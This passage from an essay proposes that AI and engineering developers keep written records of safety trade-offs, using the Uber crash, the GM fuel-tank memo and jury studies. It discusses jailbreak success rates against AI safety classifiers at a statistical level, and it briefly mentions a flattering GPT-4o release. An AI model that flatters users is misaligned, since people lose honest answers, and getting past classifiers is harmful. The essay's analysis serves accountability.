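Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking very abruptly. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it double-checked the hazard and looked for a way around it. Uber expected the operator in the driver's seat to take over if the danger was real, but no alarm sounded when the one-second delay began. After the delay, the car braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

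| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the one-second delay began |
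| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not allow for pedestrians who might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A car that brakes hard for no reason makes such crashes more likely, though those totals don't show that needless braking was to blame. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could make technical sense in a system still under development. But it objected that Uber had also ruled out hard braking to soften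 a crash and had removed other protections.

Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

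A rough calculation from the logged speeds shows how Uber's settings combined. If the car had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, without the one-second delay, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39, because another setting limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. Anyone who examined only the delay would have concluded that it made little difference.

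The main protection during that second was the operator. In autumn 2017, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber could have checked its operators' attention using recordings from its in-car cameras, but it rarely looked at them. In the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

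Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. If Uber had written down that it considered the braking delay safe because an attentive operator would take over, the move from two operators to one would have been an obvious reason to reconsider the delay.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps while watching for false alarms, and then removed it. It let the car brake hard to soften a crash, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and put a second person back in each car. It also created a safety department separate from the development and testing teams. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, down from the original limit of 45 mph. The result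 may not hold at higher speeds, but Uber could have run the same step-by-step test before the crash.

### Existing ways to record reasons

Engineers already have several methods for recording why they chose a design. One is a notation called questions, options and criteria, which researchers at a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, England, developed around 1990. The designers write down a question, list the possible answers and mark how well each answer meets each criterion. For Uber, for example, one question could be what the car should do in the first second of an emergency.

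| Option | Avoids needless hard braking | Protects a person in the road | Works with a distracted operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in silence (chosen) | Yes | No | No |
| Sound an alarm and wait | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Brake gently while checking | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Brake hard at once | No | Yes | Yes |

In this rough table, sounding an alarm at once does at least as well as silence in every column, so a reader could ask why Uber chose silence. Uber might have answered that operators would learn to ignore frequent alarms. In that case, the table needed this concern as a fourth criterion. The notation doesn't show the relative importance of the criteria, so two people could agree on every mark and still choose differently. Keeping such a record also takes time. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that AI developers tend to see documentation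 as slow, optional and unnecessary, partly because they often work on several projects at once.

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, brings a system's designers together with its users, owners and maintainers, who describe concrete situations the system must handle and rank them by importance and difficulty. The group then looks for sensitivity points, where a small design change strongly affects one quality, and trade-off points, where such a change affects several qualities. The length of Uber's delay was a trade-off point because it affected both needless braking and real collisions. The operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, so they would probably have ranked a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk near the top of the list.

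A safety case is an argument that others can challenge. It divides a main claim, such as "testing this car on public roads is acceptably safe", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Uber would have needed evidence that its operators took over in time, and the 18 phone violations would have counted against that claim. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

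The people who prepare a safety case usually want it to succeed, which is a weakness of the method. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, and an official review found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case also argues that one design is safe enough, so the people preparing it can ignore a better design at the same price.

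British safety law covers that gap by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In 1949 the Court of Appeal interpreted similar wording to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a machine guard costs £10,000 and would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death each year for 20 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth

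20 × 0.0001 × £2 million = £4,000.

The guard costs 2.5 times what it is worth, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If "grossly disproportionate" starts at three times, the employer must still fit it. The law doesn't fix that multiple, and regulators generally expect a higher one where the risk is greater. If prosecuted, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so it has a strong reason to keep a record.

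The same test could change a developer's choice between the invented settings A and B. Moving from A to B blocks 4,500 more harmless requests and prevents 0.9 misses. If a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false positive, that benefit is worth 1,800 false positives, so a developer that compares the two totals should choose A. Under a rule with a multiple of three, it would have to choose B, because 4,500 is only 2.5 times 1,800. Readers therefore couldn't check the choice from a record that gives the exchange rate but omits the multiple.

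### Why runtime logs are not enough

AI developers already keep logs of what their safeguards do. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) describe a safety system they built for small language models. It makes four decisions about each request: whether to admit it, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. A "Decision Trace" records the rule or threshold applied, the evidence and the outcome for each decision. The system logs approvals as well as blocks, since letting a request through is also a decision. In one example, it blocked a request for bomb-making instructions and logged the name of the rule responsible.

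These traces can explain a single refusal, which helps a user who wants to contest it, but they don't explain why the developer chose the rules. In a test on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD stopped 88% of the harmful ones and allowed 89.5% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails, a competing system, stopped only 52% of the harmful prompts but allowed every harmless one. If 10 of every million real requests were harmful and these rates held, SAFESHIELD would stop 3.6 more harmful requests per million than NeMo and block about 105,000 more harmless ones. It would be the better choice only if allowing a harmful request were at least 29,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A developer could keep a perfect trace of every blocked request without recording whether it believed the difference was that large.

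The Uber investigation had the same gap. The car's data let the NTSB reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash to within hundredths of a second, but the agency relied on what Uber said afterward to explain the purpose of the delay.

### Ten fields

A record of the design choice can be short. It should first state the product, version, users and date it covers, then list the options, including releasing later or not at all. Next, it should report the attributes the developer measured, with the results, their uncertainty and the test conditions. It should then give the exchange rate between those attributes and explain where it came from.

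A 1973 memo from General Motors (GM) shows why the fourth field matters. In it, Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, estimated how much it would be worth to prevent deaths in fuel fires. According to *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), the memo valued each death at $200,000, which made preventing all such fires in new cars worth $2.20 per car. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit said that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59 per car, which was more than the memo's valuation would justify.

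Because the memo stated its $200,000 figure, Viscusi could challenge it. He likens the figure to Ford's use of average court awards, which mainly compensate families for lost income. Economists usually start instead from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. Using a value of $7 million, in line with research around 2000, Viscusi calculates that preventing the fires was worth $77 per car, so GM should have moved the tank.

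His correction exaggerates the gap because it compares 1973 dollars with 2000 dollars. Prices roughly quadrupled between those years, so $7 million in 2000 was about $1.75 million in 1973, and the benefit was closer to $19 per car, which still made moving the tank worthwhile. On his figures of 55 deaths and 5 million new cars a year, moving the tank is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than about $780,000. The sensitivity field should contain this kind of threshold, because a reader can agree that a life is worth more than $780,000 without settling on an exact value.

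The record should also name the people the developer consulted and quote any dissent. For example, OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and a dissent field would have put their doubts next to the good test scores. The record should name the person who made the decision and list the events that would reopen it. The EU's code of practice already requires such a list for the judgement that a model's risks are acceptable. The developer should leave the last field empty at release and later use its runtime logs to fill in what happened.

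### The record for Anthropic's last two classifiers

Anthropic's choice between its two-stage cascade and its production-grade system is a good test of the format, because the company published more about that choice than most developers publish about theirs.

| Field | What Anthropic has published | Still empty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, January 2026 | |
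| Options | The cascade, the production-grade system and two earlier systems | Other thresholds, or waiting for a better probe |
| Measurements | Relative computing 27.8 and 3.5; real queries refused 0.036% and 0.050%; serious weaknesses 5 in 569,000 test queries and 1 in 198,000 | Margins of error, and refusals by subject |
| Exchange rate and source | | Empty |
| People consulted | Paid outside testers, who attacked both systems | Users, scientists and possible victims |
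| Dissent | | Empty |
| Sensitivity | | Empty |
| Decision maker | A paper with 29 authors, all at Anthropic | The person who approved the choice |
| Triggers for review | | Empty |
| Later outcomes | | Empty |

A research paper has a different purpose from a decision record, and Anthropic may have the missing answers in its own files. But an outsider would need most of those answers to check the claim that the production-grade system offers the best trade-off.

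The measurements field also depends on what the developer decides to count. The cascade beats the earlier exchange classifier on computing, weaknesses per query and refusals. But Cunningham and colleagues report that testers took 33 hours on average to find each serious weakness in the cascade, less time than they took with the exchange classifier. If time to discovery counts as an attribute, the cascade no longer dominates. The difference is based on only five finds against two and could easily be chance, but a record should show that the developer considered this measure and why the developer left it out of the comparison.

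One result in their paper could help with the exchange rate. They tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions while using two known jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get much worse help than a legitimate user would, so the miss would do less harm. The size of the drop depended on the jailbreak, though, and a future one might reduce accuracy less.

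Filling in the other fields would not take long. To take an invented example, the entry for the exchange rate might be that Anthropic would spend up to $2 on computing to avoid refusing one harmless query, based on interviews with 40 chemists. That is below the break-even value of about $5 per extra refusal at one cent a query, so the production-grade system would be the better choice. The sensitivity field would list the $5 break-even value. The triggers might be a universal jailbreak or a refusal rate above 3% on university-level chemistry questions.

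A reader could challenge every part of that. A chemist might say that a refusal loses her an afternoon, which is worth far more than $2. Someone else might find that Anthropic used $50 for the same kind of refusal in another product. If chemistry refusals reached 4% and Anthropic did nothing, outsiders could point out that it had ignored its own trigger.

### False precision, hindsight and attackers

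Writing "one miss equals 5,000 refusals" could make the ratio look known when it may be little more than a guess. Ivey, for example, warned in his memo that a human life was "really beyond value", but the calculation still used $200,000. Developers can reduce this problem by giving a range, or by saying only which side of the break-even point they are on, which is all they need to choose between A and B. Leaving out the number doesn't avoid the judgement, because the choice of setting still implies one.

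More seriously, the reasons may be invented. A company could choose a setting to meet a launch date and then write a record that mentions only safety and usefulness. Dating the record before release helps, because the author doesn't yet know how the decision will turn out. A developer can prove the date without publishing the document by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even a comma produces a different string. The developer publishes the string on release day and the document a year later, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the text has not changed.

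This doesn't prove that the reasons were sincere. A company could prepare two records with different reasons, publish the strings for both, and later reveal whichever record looked better. Requiring one numbered record per release would prevent this. The company could still lie in that record, but the lie would have to fit test results and internal messages from the same period, which a court or regulator might one day read.

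Publishing everything could also help attackers. If a developer discloses that its classifier misses a certain kind of biology question, people will ask that kind of question. Most of the ten fields carry little of this risk. An attacker learns almost nothing from the name of the decision maker or the value placed on a refusal. The developer can withhold exact thresholds and current weaknesses until it has replaced the system, then publish them. Anthropic did something like this when Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack that had worked on its previous generation of classifiers, alongside the newer design intended to resist them.

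An independent auditor could read the withheld parts in confidence. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find companies' internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. An outside auditor could confirm that the record existed before release, that the measurements match the raw data and that the developer acted when a trigger occurred. But audits compare a company with a standard, and no standard sets how many refusals a developer should accept to avoid one miss. An auditor could confirm that the developer followed its own exchange rate between the two, but the public or a regulator would still have to judge whether that rate was acceptable. The developer would therefore need to publish the rate even if it withheld much of the evidence.

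### Legal exposure

Ivey's memo later hurt GM in court. One jury that heard about it awarded $101 million in punitive damages. In 1999 another jury awarded $4.8 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Few company lawyers would be reassured to learn that an appeals court overturned the first verdict and a judge cut the second award to about $1.1 billion.

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for the risk analysis itself. Almost 500 jury-eligible people read about a fatal car accident. In the main versions, the manufacturer had declined to spend $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per death. Each group read a different account of how the company had decided. Viscusi later summarised the results together with a follow-up study of 206 people.

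| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the court award in the case | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
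| Analysis, with an explanation of how earlier ones had improved safety (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method did worst with jurors. Viscusi suggests that they treated the value it placed on a life as a starting point and felt they had to award more to make the company care more about safety. An AI developer could fare similarly if its record showed that it had accepted one successful attack to spare 5,000 users a refusal, and the jury had just heard from the victim of that attack.

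MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the finding but questions what follows from it. Experiments like this can show that a bias exists, but they are unsuitable for measuring its size in real trials, where jurors deliberate together and hear from both sides. The participants also may not have made a mistake. They may believe that a company deserves more blame for knowingly accepting a death than for failing to think about it. If so, explaining the mathematics more clearly would not change the verdict.

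The experiment also covers only companies that decided against the safety measure. A car maker that valued a life at $9.1 million, as US transport regulators did by 2015, would have approved a change costing $4 million per death prevented. The experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a company whose analysis led it to be more cautious.

Avoiding analysis doesn't protect a company from punishment either, since 85% of participants wanted to punish the one that had done none. Viscusi argues that car makers learned from verdicts like those against GM to stop writing such analyses, and that this contributed to a later disaster involving a faulty GM ignition switch, which investigators had linked to 13 deaths by 2014. GM had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", and people in safety meetings nodded at proposals that everyone knew would not be carried out. Viscusi found no sign that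 GM had ever weighed the cost of fixing the switch against the risk. However, he infers the link to the earlier verdicts without direct proof, and a company can have a poor safety culture for many other reasons.

His remedy is legal protection for good analyses. If a company followed the government's procedures and used the government's value for a life, and the analysis showed that a safety measure was not worthwhile, the company could present the analysis in court but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. A company would lose this protection if its analysis favoured a measure that it had not adopted. Companies might also file their analyses with the regulator for approval.

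This would be hard to copy for AI, because no government publishes an official value for a wrongful refusal or a successful jailbreak. A legislature could instead protect any record that the developer filed before release, kept up to date and followed. But keeping records out of court would also hide them from the people with the most reason to check them. A narrower rule could let plaintiffs use the record to argue that the developer chose badly, but not that weighing the risk was itself reckless.
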